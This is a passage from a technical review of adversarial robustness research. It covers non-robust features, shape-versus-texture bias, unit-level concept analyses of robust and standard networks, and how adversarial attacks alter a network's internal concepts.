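where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to $x$, and the infimum ($\inf$) is the value under the worst of them. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above 0, but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$. The attacker can make such a feature point to the wrong label on average.

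Suppose an input has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. The first equals the label in 90% of cases and its opposite in the rest. The second is always 0.05 times the label. After scaling, the two features are $x_1$ and $20x_2$, with usefulness 0.8 and 1. Under the worst attack, the usefulness of the first falls to 0.7 and that of the second to −1, because a change of 0.1 reverses the sign of $x_2$. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ gets every clean input right and every attacked input wrong, while one that uses only $x_1$ gets 90% right in both cases. Ordinary training favours $x_2$, while adversarial training favours $x_1$. The robust classifier is therefore 10 points less accurate on clean inputs than the ordinary one, and real robust networks are also less accurate on clean inputs in the benchmarks.

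### Training on images rebuilt from a robust network

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, a network trained in the ordinary way on images without them should be robust. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image $x$ they searched for a new image $x_r$ that produced nearly the same activations in the last layer before the output:

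$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

where $g$ maps an image to those activations. The search started from another training image, chosen at random, and the result received the label of $x$. Whatever the robust network responds to should then agree with the label, and everything else comes from the random starting image, which has nothing to do with it. As a control, they rebuilt a second set of images from a standard network. The table gives their results on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with $\ell_2$ budgets.

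| Training method and images | Unaltered images | Attack, budget 0.25 | Attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The third row shows that the data affect robustness and that ordinary training doesn't always produce a fully vulnerable network. Stronger attacks lowered the robust accuracy by no more than 2 points. Networks with other architectures gave the same result, so the rebuilt images don't just encode the robust network's weights.

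Still, most of the robustness disappears at the larger budget. Part of the loss comes from the switch from rebuilt to real images. At the smaller budget, robust accuracy was 77% on rebuilt training images, 62% on rebuilt test images and 48% on real ones.

### Training on attacked images with the attacker's labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues attacked each training image until a standard network assigned it to a target class, then labelled it as that class. The resulting data look mislabelled to a person, since a picture of a dog, for example, may be labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

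In one version they chose the targets at random, so the visible content of a picture was unrelated to its label. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so every picture of a dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would classify real dogs as frogs and get almost every test image wrong.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the new network got 63.3% right with random targets and 43.7% with fixed ones. On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, it got 87.9% and 64.4%. The fixed-target network's answers matched what the visible content would have taught it on only 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images. When the attacks came from a robust network instead, the new network got 5.8% right and followed the visible content on 65.5%.

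Attacks on standard networks therefore add patterns that help to classify real photographs. This may also explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Among five architectures compared, those that learned more from images attacked with a ResNet-50 were also easier to fool with that network's adversarial examples.

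### The 2019 objections and the replies

The online journal Distill published six comments on these results in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an attack can also add a little of a robust feature. If a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an attack that can change it by at most 0.1 can't reverse it. But when the target labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, so even a shift of 0.1 towards the target creates a weak correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test images with random targets but only 6.81% with fixed ones. Leakage may therefore explain a good part of the 63.3%, but it doesn't explain the 43.7%.

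A more fundamental objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. The attack minimizes

$$L(f, x', y_{\mathrm{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x', y)\big]$$

where $L$ is the loss, $f$ is now the network under attack, $x'$ is the altered image and $f_i$ are ten other networks trained for the same task. The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class, and the second keeps the other networks at the correct label $y$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of images but transferred to a newly trained network on only 0.8%. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. In a repetition of the fixed-target experiment, networks trained on the new attacks got 2.5% of the real test images right, against 23.7% with PGD.

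Nakkiran also showed how such bugs can arise. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, where the pixels had slight noise and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network that had memorised the training set, including the wrong labels, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network had still been robust after one pass through the data.

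Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that such bugs exist. They took Nakkiran's examples as support for their account of transfer, because the examples don't transfer and networks learn nothing useful from them. They said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the data alone cause them, only that removing bugs won't be enough while networks rely on non-robust features. This narrower claim is well supported, but it means that a network without any non-robust features could still be vulnerable.

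Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was just copying the old one, since networks can also learn from other kinds of mislabelled data. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this amounts to copying features, which would help on real photographs only if those features were predictive. I think they're right, because copying explains how the information reaches the new network but not why it is useful.

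Nakkiran also criticized the definition itself as vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all the data. Suppose that in every real image the first value, $x_1$, is 0.3 times the label and the second, $x_2$, is 0. Then $x_1$ and $x_1 + 5x_2$ are equal on every real image. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, then on an image with label 1 they can lower $x_1$ only from 0.3 to 0.2, but can lower $x_1 + 5x_2$ to −0.3. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on its values for inputs that never occur in the data.

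The function $x_1 + 5x_2$ combines a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. Goh raised this kind of combination in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows it, but argued that it could not have produced the fixed-target result, because the attack would have reversed only the useless part and the new network would have learned the wrong label from the useful part.

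### Later tests

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful for networks that learn without labels. They trained networks on rebuilt images with three such methods, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and then fitted a linear classifier to the activations. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy with original images and used the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary supervised training as the score. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features scored 0.307. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

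This result limits how widely non-robust features are useful, but it doesn't contradict the original definition, which requires only that a feature predict the label. The visible content of the non-robust images came from random starting pictures. A method trained without labels is much more likely to learn that content than a faint pattern on top of it, even if the pattern predicts the label.

Their second finding is a bigger problem for the original argument. Ordinary training on robust CIFAR-10 images gave only 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, so data that supposedly contain only robust features don't make a network reliably robust.

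In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. They repeated the experiment with the attacker's labels and got 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed targets, so the main effect replicated. Their network trained on robust images kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations of up to 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%.

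To find out what the attacks exploited, they trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. If an attack changed the copies' average output about as much as a real change of class would, they took it to exploit features of the data. If the output barely moved, they called the attack a bug. For a standard network at 1/255, about 64% of successful attacks moved the output by less than a tenth of that distance. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. By this measure, bugs are common at very small budgets, while attacks at the usual budget mostly exploit features. (The copies share an architecture and a training method, so a weakness typical of either would also count as a feature of the data.)

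Bugs explained few of the successful attacks on the network trained on robust images at 8/255. It had gone back to using non-robust features, even though its training images were supposed to lack them. Crawford and colleagues argue that this happened because robust features can contain non-robust ones. In the example above, $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $x_1 - 5x_2$ are both non-robust, but their average is $x_1$, which is robust. A network trained on data where $x_1$ predicts the label could learn any of these three features.

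Training methods also affect the two weaknesses differently. Sharpness-aware minimization, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights, reduced the share of bugs and raised accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. It did not make the features more robust. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that altered them averaged 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

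Non-robust features occur in medical images as well as everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five medical datasets and got accuracy well above chance on all of them, including 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%. They did not run the fixed-target version, so leakage of robust features may account for part of that accuracy. On the tissue images, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images from 24.89% to 45.78%.

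### From robust features to robust concepts

None of these experiments extracted concepts. Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the input as a feature, and they take a neural network's features to be the activations of its last layer before the output. The claim that robust networks rely on robust concepts therefore goes beyond these results and needs separate evidence.

The two ideas can be connected because the strength of an activation along a concept direction is a number for each image. That makes it a feature, and one can calculate its usefulness with and without an attack. But a concept set may leave out the features that matter, because non-robust features are often faint, and both matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders tend to lose faint patterns. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses strong signals as robust features and weak ones as non-robust features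 in its artificial data, though the original definition doesn't mention strength.

Testing concepts one at a time can also mislead. If an extraction method returned $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $x_1 - 5x_2$ as two concepts, both would fail the robustness test, although a network that averaged them would be robust. What the network does with its concepts matters as much as which ones it has. (A rival explanation, announced in the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), places the weakness in how concepts share a layer.)

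### Representations and gradients that look meaningful

The main reason to expect robust concepts anyway is that the inner workings of robust networks look more meaningful to people. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported this for the gradient of the loss, which shows how much each pixel affects the error. The gradient highlights parts of the image that matter to a human viewer in robust networks, but mostly looks like noise in standard ones. Researchers call this effect perceptually aligned gradients.

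In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found a similar difference in the last layer before the output. They altered one photograph until its activations nearly matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used a standard network, but it resembled the second when they used a robust one, even if the second belonged to a class absent from the training data. Matching the robust network's activations closely required changes to the image far larger than those allowed during its training.

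They also altered images to maximize a single unit's activation. In robust networks this produced recognizable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, and a given unit produced the same pattern from different starting images. In standard networks the results were mostly meaningless.

This comes close to evidence for robust concepts, but it relies largely on visual inspection and doesn't count each network's concepts. The method also follows gradients, which are noisy in standard networks, so it may miss concepts that are there. Bau and colleagues used real photographs and no gradients, and found many units in standard networks that detect recognisable objects.

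The choice of layer also matters. In their Distill reply, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's activations, relative to the usual distance between the activations for two images. The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet networks with standard training were almost as robust as those of a robust ResNet. Comparing concepts in early layers might therefore show little difference between a standard and a robust network.

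### The off-manifold account

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offered an explanation for the meaningful gradients. Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, and realistic images occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A small change can follow this surface, which gives another realistic image, or leave it. A network is off-manifold robust if changes that leave the surface account for only a small part of its sensitivity to random noise. Its gradient is aligned with the surface if

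$$\frac{\|\nabla_x f(x) - P_x \nabla_x f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2} \le \rho$$

for a small $\rho$. Here $f$ is the network's score for a class, and $P_x$ keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface at $x$. The fraction is thus the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface.

Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two properties are equivalent for very small random noise. This is because a tiny change to the input shifts the output by the product of the gradient and the change, so changes off the surface don't affect the output exactly when the gradient has no component in that direction.

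In the earlier example, real images always have $x_2 = 0$, so the surface is the $x_1$ axis. The function $x_1 + 5x_2$ has gradient (1, 5), and the off-surface component accounts for 25/26 of the gradient's squared length. Robust training can shrink the 5 to 0 without changing the function's value on any real image, but shrinking the 1 weakens the signal that separates the classes. Robust training should therefore remove the off-surface component first. Srinivas and colleagues make this argument for one kind of robust training, which penalizes large gradients, and acknowledge having no rigorous proof for deep networks.

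Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. As they strengthened robust training, sensitivity to changes off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at an intermediate strength, so more natural-looking gradients don't always mean more robustness. "Natural" here means similar to the gradients of an image-generating model, as measured automatically rather than by human judges.

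*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still relies on this account when it uses robust networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's answer. But the account can't fully explain adversarial examples. If attacks on standard networks only pushed images off the surface, they would contain nothing that helps to classify real photographs, and the fixed-target experiment would have failed. Ordinary attacks probably both push images off the surface and add useful features, as Nakkiran suggested.

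The two parts are hard to separate in practice. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. An autoencoder mainly keeps the details that matter for reconstruction, so it may discard a faint but predictive texture, which would then count as lying off the surface.

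## Which concepts robust networks contain

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues judged robust networks mainly by looking at images generated from them. Other researchers have labelled the units of robust and standard networks by concept and counted them, or tested which visual cues each network follows. Early comparisons found that robust networks rely more than standard ones on an object's outline and less on its surface, yet the same networks had more units for colours and textures and fewer for whole objects.

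### Shape against texture

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared three standard image classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) with robust versions of the same architectures. They trained the robust versions on seven-step PGD attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.

Their main test used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The answer "cat" counts as a choice of shape, "elephant" counts as a choice of texture, and any other answer is ignored. The shape bias is

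$$B_{\mathrm{shape}} = \frac{N_{\mathrm{shape}}}{N_{\mathrm{shape}} + N_{\mathrm{texture}}}$$

where the two $N$ are the numbers of such answers. On average, the standard networks chose shape about 25% of the time and the robust ones about 67%. For ResNet-50, the share rose from 22.2% to 70.4%.

Chen and colleagues also removed one kind of clue at a time. They cut photographs into 4, 16 or 64 patches and shuffled them, which destroys the shape but keeps most of the texture. To remove texture, they repainted photographs in random styles, reduced them to pure black and white, or kept only the silhouette. They used only photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly before these changes. The table shows their results for ResNet-50.

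| Test images | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| All ImageNet test images, unaltered | 76.13% | 57.90% |
| All ImageNet test images, attacked | 0.35% | 36.11% |
| Shuffled patches | 58.04% | 34.46% |
| Random styles | 10.68% | 15.62% |
| Black and white | 16.96% | 53.89% |
| Silhouettes | 3.95% | 22.30% |
| 15 common corruptions, average | 56.92% | 48.80% |

The choice of photographs favours the robust network. The 27,343 images that both networks classified correctly are about 94% of those the robust network got right, but only 72% of those the standard network got right. This bias can't explain the pattern, because the standard network still did better on shuffled patches.

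Relying on shape did not make the robust network better with degraded images in general. It got 3.4% of low-contrast images right, compared with 61.5% for the standard network, and 3.7% of images with artificial fog, compared with 64.5%. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023) also found that adversarially trained networks chose by shape more often but lost much of their accuracy when contrast changed. A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint signals, and low contrast makes every signal faint.

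### What the shape test measures

Cue-conflict results are hard to interpret because the score, shape bias, is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Suppose a standard network gives 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers, for a shape bias of 25%. If adversarial training destroyed most of the network's ability to recognise textures, leaving 200 shape answers and 100 texture answers, its shape bias would rise to 67% even though it recognised no more shapes than before. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) raises this objection among several others.

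The figures from Chen and colleagues suggest that robust networks also gave a larger number of shape answers. Each network gave between 669 and 877 answers that counted. Even in the least favourable combination, a robust network gave about 437 shape answers and a standard one at most about 231.

The other objections are harder to answer. The images are poor, and people identified the shape in only 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. The test also includes only 16 broad classes, so if a network's first choice is "rabbit", which is not among them, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". When networks could choose any ImageNet label, they named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%.

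Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore built a test with separate images for each clue. For shape, they drew white outlines of objects such as clocks and hourglasses on a black background. For texture, they rearranged patches from inside objects such as strawberries and cheetahs. A network's sensitivity to shape is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of shape images and $r_i$ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking for image $i$. A correct first choice scores 1, a correct second choice 0.5 and a correct hundredth choice 0.01. Texture sensitivity works the same way.

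When 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were compared with a standard one, the old test showed a clear shift towards shape (p = 0.00005), but the new test showed no significant shift (p = 0.49). The robust networks were not more sensitive to either clue.

This result is weaker evidence against a shape bias than it looks. Kim, Lee and colleagues expected adversarial training to favour neither clue, and they took the null result as support for their test. They also scored networks on all the images, so a general loss of accuracy lowers measured sensitivity to both clues. Chen and colleagues largely avoided that problem by using photographs that both networks could classify.

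The premise that standard networks prefer texture is also in doubt. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on ordinary photographs with one type of visual cue suppressed at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away and 83% when the patches of a 3 by 3 grid were shuffled, which breaks up the overall shape. It kept only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts, so it relied mainly on local pieces of shape. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% with the 6 by 6 grid, so even standard networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in the cues they rely on.

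Signal strength may describe the difference between robust and standard networks better than shape versus texture does. The two ResNet-50 networks in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) were more closely matched, with 75.8% accuracy for the standard one and 71.5% for the robust one. The study tested them on photographs altered with two filters. A median filter removes weak edges and keeps strong ones, and after repeated use the robust network overtook the standard one. Gaussian blur softens all edges alike, and the standard network stayed ahead by about the same margin. If robust networks simply relied on large shapes, blur should have favoured them too, since it leaves large shapes visible.

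### More units for colours and textures, fewer for objects

Chen and colleagues then analysed their networks with Network Dissection, which labels a unit by the image regions it responds to. They examined 1,152 units in AlexNet, 5,808 in GoogLeNet and 3,904 in ResNet-50. After adversarial training, between 10% and 15% of these units had switched to detecting colours or textures.

| Change in the number of units after adversarial training | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
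|---|---|---|
| Colours | +117% | +102% |
| Textures | +7% | +34% |
| Objects | −28% | −20% |

ResNet-50 followed the same trend. The remaining object units tended to detect simpler things. Compared with the standard AlexNet, the robust one had 30 fewer units for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Its units were also slightly more selective, each responding to an average of 22.4 labelled concepts, compared with 26.1 in the standard network.

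Robust networks' preference for shape seems to conflict with their larger number of texture units. Chen and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and counted how many of the network's shape and texture answers on cue-conflict images changed. Units labelled as texture detectors affected almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers in the standard AlexNet, but affected both about equally in the robust one. So although the robust network as a whole preferred shape, its individual units detected low-level features that contributed to both kinds of answer.

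Part of the conflict comes from the labels. One unit in the standard AlexNet had the texture label "spiralled" but also responded to wheels and clocks, and switching it off changed 18 shape answers and 22 texture answers. Network Dissection has no category for lines or outlines, so a unit that helps detect shapes may get a texture label.

The change in units can also occur without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on randomly restyled pictures. It classified images by shape 81% of the time, and had more colour and texture units and fewer object units than a standard network. Further training on ordinary photographs reversed both changes.

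Another proposed mechanism is that robust networks have smoother filters, in which neighbouring weights are similar. Chen and colleagues found that the average difference between neighbouring weights fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. A network can therefore become robust without its filters becoming smoother on average.

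Smoothness alone doesn't limit how far an attacker can shift a filter's output either. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can shift the output of a smooth filter with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) by 0.12, and can do the same to an alternating filter with weights (1, −1, 1, −1). But the smooth filter tends to produce a stronger signal on photographs, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. On an evenly grey patch with pixel values of 0.5, for example, the smooth filter outputs 2 and the alternating one outputs 0. The same attack therefore tends to change the smooth filter's output by a smaller proportion.

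### Concept-Monitor and the missing dog units

Network Dissection needs images in which people have marked each concept. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) avoids this requirement by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The method runs many images through a network and labels each unit with the word whose CLIP scores best match the unit's activations across those images. If even the best match is weak, the method treats the unit as uninterpretable.

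*Explaining the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks Through the Concepts They Learn* compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of them adversarially with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The standard network reached 94.29% accuracy on unaltered images and almost 0% under attack. The robust network reached 83.42% on unaltered images and 50.00% under attack. The table shows what the units in the last group of layers before the output detected.

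| Concept | Units in the standard network | Units in the robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 2 | 30 |
| Dogs | 15 | 1 |
| Cars | 11 | 3 |
| Cats | 10 | 3 |

The networks resembled each other early in training and began to diverge after about five of the 40 passes through the data. The standard network then developed units for objects, while the robust one kept relying on colours. Khan and colleagues suggest that object units depend on fine detail, which attacks easily disturb, and that losing these units may explain the robust network's lower accuracy on unaltered images.

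Alternatively, a robust network might have few object units simply because it has learned the task less well. In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues found that a standard network gains object units as training progresses. Comparing the robust network with a standard network whose training was stopped at about 83% accuracy would distinguish the two explanations. If the standard network also had few dog units, the shortage would have little to do with attacks.

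A network can also have information about dogs without having a dog unit. The robust network still classified most images correctly, so it probably spreads that information over several units. Bau and colleagues showed with a rotation experiment that spreading information this way can remove most of the detectors without changing any of the network's outputs.

### Whether robust networks are more interpretable

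Many researchers consider robust networks more interpretable than standard ones, which seems to conflict with the loss of object units. The evidence for greater interpretability comes mostly from gradients, which make more sense to people in robust networks, as Itazuri and colleagues also found. Unit counts instead measure whether single units match human words.

Both findings can hold for the same network. Suppose a robust network recognises a dog by adding up the outputs of 20 units that detect brown patches and curved edges. The gradient of the "dog" score could trace the animal clearly, because all 20 units respond to visible parts of it. Yet none of them would count as a dog unit. A standard network might have a dog unit that also responds to faint patterns no person can see, and its gradient would look like noise.

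Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide a third measure, because they can find concepts spread over many units. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports that, at the same sparsity, SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately when the network is more robust.

The best-controlled comparison comes from a language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training two identical copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens (pieces of text) in the same order. One copy had ordinary training, while the other also trained on ten-step attacks that changed the numerical vectors representing the tokens, not the text itself. Under attack, the standard model's loss rose by 1.642 and the robust model's by 0.362.

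Elimadi compared the models on a task where both were over 99% accurate: completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". At the relevant words, 1,196 SAE concepts were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one. In the robust model, 276 concepts accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on the answer, compared with 343 in the standard one.

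Fewer concepts need not mean a simpler mechanism, so Elimadi also measured how many internal connections each model needed for the task. The method keeps the $k$ connections with the largest estimated effect and gives all others the values they would have if the names were swapped. The share of the behaviour that survives is

$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\mathrm{circuit}_k) - Y(\mathrm{corrupt})}{Y(\mathrm{clean}) - Y(\mathrm{corrupt})}$$

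Here $Y$ is the correct name's score minus the wrong name's score. It is measured with only the $k$ connections intact, with all connections carrying swapped values, and with the whole model intact. If the three values are 3.2, −4 and 4, the share is 7.2/8, or 90%. The table gives the smallest tested number of connections, out of 32,491, that reached each share.

| Share of behaviour recovered | Standard model | Robust model |
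|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model is much easier to explain almost completely, although the standard model is easier to explain roughly. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks, and in another pair of models trained on different text.

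The robust model may be simpler partly because it lost some abilities. On a second task, where the models had to continue a span of years with a later year, the standard model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442. The robust model used fewer concepts there too, but perhaps only because it did the task less well. The names task is more convincing evidence because both models did it almost perfectly.

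### Robustness without an attacker

Concept counts have also failed to explain a different kind of robustness. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) studied distribution shift, in which a network trained or tested on one kind of image is then tested on another, such as sketches of ImageNet objects. Unlike adversarial examples, these images aren't chosen to fool a particular network. CLIP models lose much less accuracy on them than networks trained only on ImageNet do.

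Crabbé and colleagues tested each direction that the classifier uses in the last layer for 1,197 labelled concepts. They counted a concept as present if a direction separated images containing the concept from images without it at an average precision of at least 0.9. The robust CLIP models contained many more concepts than networks trained only on ImageNet.

But some CLIP models trained on a smaller set of captioned ImageNet pictures also contained many concepts, and these models were not robust. Models trained with titles, or with titles and descriptions, had many concepts, while a model also trained with the pictures' tags had barely more concepts than an ordinary ImageNet network. Having many concepts is therefore not enough to make a model robust, and learning from language seems a better explanation for why some models have so many.

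Extreme activations tracked robustness more closely. A few units had activations far above the average in many of the robust models and in none of the non-robust ones. These activations aren't necessary for robustness, since further training on ImageNet removed them but the models kept part of their robustness.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, studied blur and random noise. These corruptions do not depend on the network, so the study provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, despite the word "adversarial" in its title. The researchers fine-tuned copies of an image classifier, each on 10,000 blurred or noisy pictures. Accuracy on new blurred pictures rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Training on one corruption did not help with the other.

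Gao, Agarwal and colleagues then trained SAEs on the original and the retrained networks and compared the concepts active in a clean picture with those active in its corrupted version. The similarities had almost the same distribution in both networks, so they concluded that the learned concepts had not fundamentally changed.

Their measure can't fully support that conclusion. It measures how much corruption changes the active concepts in each network, so two networks with entirely different concepts could get identical scores. They also examined only one layer near the end of the network, so the improvement could come from how later parts use that layer's concepts. Still, the result shows that accuracy on corrupted images can rise considerably without the active concepts becoming much more stable.

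### How much these comparisons explain

All this evidence is descriptive. The comparisons on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 show that adversarial training changes which units a network has, but the robust networks were also less accurate. Elimadi's comparison deals with this problem best, at least for one task in one small language model.

None of the studies used a concept set to predict how well an unfamiliar network would resist attack. Elimadi came closest by training six models with different mixtures and strengths of attack. The SAE results generally became simpler as robustness increased. But all six models had adversarial training, so the SAE results might reflect only the strength of that training. A better test would include networks that became robust in other ways, and non-robust networks with many colour units.

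The missing experiment would directly change which concepts a network learns and then measure its robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues switched off units but measured only shape and texture answers. Khan and colleagues' training penalty, which encourages units to cover more concepts, would be a suitable way to make the change. In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, it raised the average number of interpretable units from 106 to 148 and accuracy from 47.5% to 48.3%. Attacking networks trained with and without this penalty would test whether a broader set of concepts affects robustness.

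## What an attack changes in a network's concepts

Robust and standard networks differ in so many ways that comparisons between them are hard to interpret. An alternative is to compare a single network's concepts for the same image before and after an attack, which keeps the weights and training data the same. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*.

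They took five ImageNet classifiers with ordinary training (VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNet, ResNet18 and ResNet50) and 50 photographs from each of eight classes, such as taxis, zebras and bananas. They attacked every photograph towards each of the other seven classes with three methods, which made 42,000 attacked images across the five networks. Two of the methods, PGD and the similar basic iterative method (BIM), stay within a fixed budget. The third, the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), looks for the smallest perturbation that works by minimizing

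$$\|\delta\|_p + \beta\, h(x+\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $h$ is a penalty that is zero or negative only if the network outputs the target class, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Mikriukov and colleagues also pasted an adversarial patch onto each of the 400 clean photographs. The patch is a small visible pattern that makes many networks classify an image as "banana".

### Changes that grow with depth

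The cosine similarity between a layer's activations for the clean image and for the attacked one fell faster and faster towards the end of the network. In the last layers examined in ResNet50 and MobileNet, it dropped to about 0.2 under BIM and PGD. C&W generally changed the activations less. Adversarial patches changed the early layers about as much as BIM and PGD did, but changed the last layers only about as much as C&W did.

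A similarity of 0.2 is hard to interpret because two clean photographs might also have quite different activations in a late layer, and Mikriukov and colleagues did not report that comparison. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared attacks with random noise of the same strength. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 until the final activations for each class gathered closely around the class average, with the ten averages pointing in directions as different as possible. The noise hardly disturbed this pattern but the attacks destroyed it, so the large movement in late layers is specific to attacks, at least in these networks.

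The early layers kept more information about the correct class. Su and colleagues assigned each attacked image to the nearest class average in an early layer and got about 40% right, although the network itself got none right. The attack was aimed at the network's final answer, so this result doesn't show that early layers are robust. An attack aimed at an early layer might do much more damage there.

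### Extracting concepts again after the attack

Mikriukov and colleagues then used ICE, a form of matrix factorization, to extract concepts separately from the clean and the attacked images. They chose late layers, where the activations had changed most. In one example, attacks made ResNet18 classify fire trucks as taxis. After the BIM attack, the windshield concept highlighted different areas, the concept for the bottom of the cabin fell from first to third in importance, and a new concept appeared that a person could not interpret. The C&W attack also moved the cabin concept to third place, but every concept still had a counterpart.

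Mikriukov and colleagues counted how many concepts attacks changed across networks and pairs of classes. They matched concepts from clean and attacked images by how much their saliency maps overlapped, and counted a concept as changed if the overlap fell below a threshold (75%, 50% or 25%). BIM and PGD changed similar numbers of concepts, while C&W changed the fewest. The researchers concluded that attacks modify concepts and that strong attacks even replace them.

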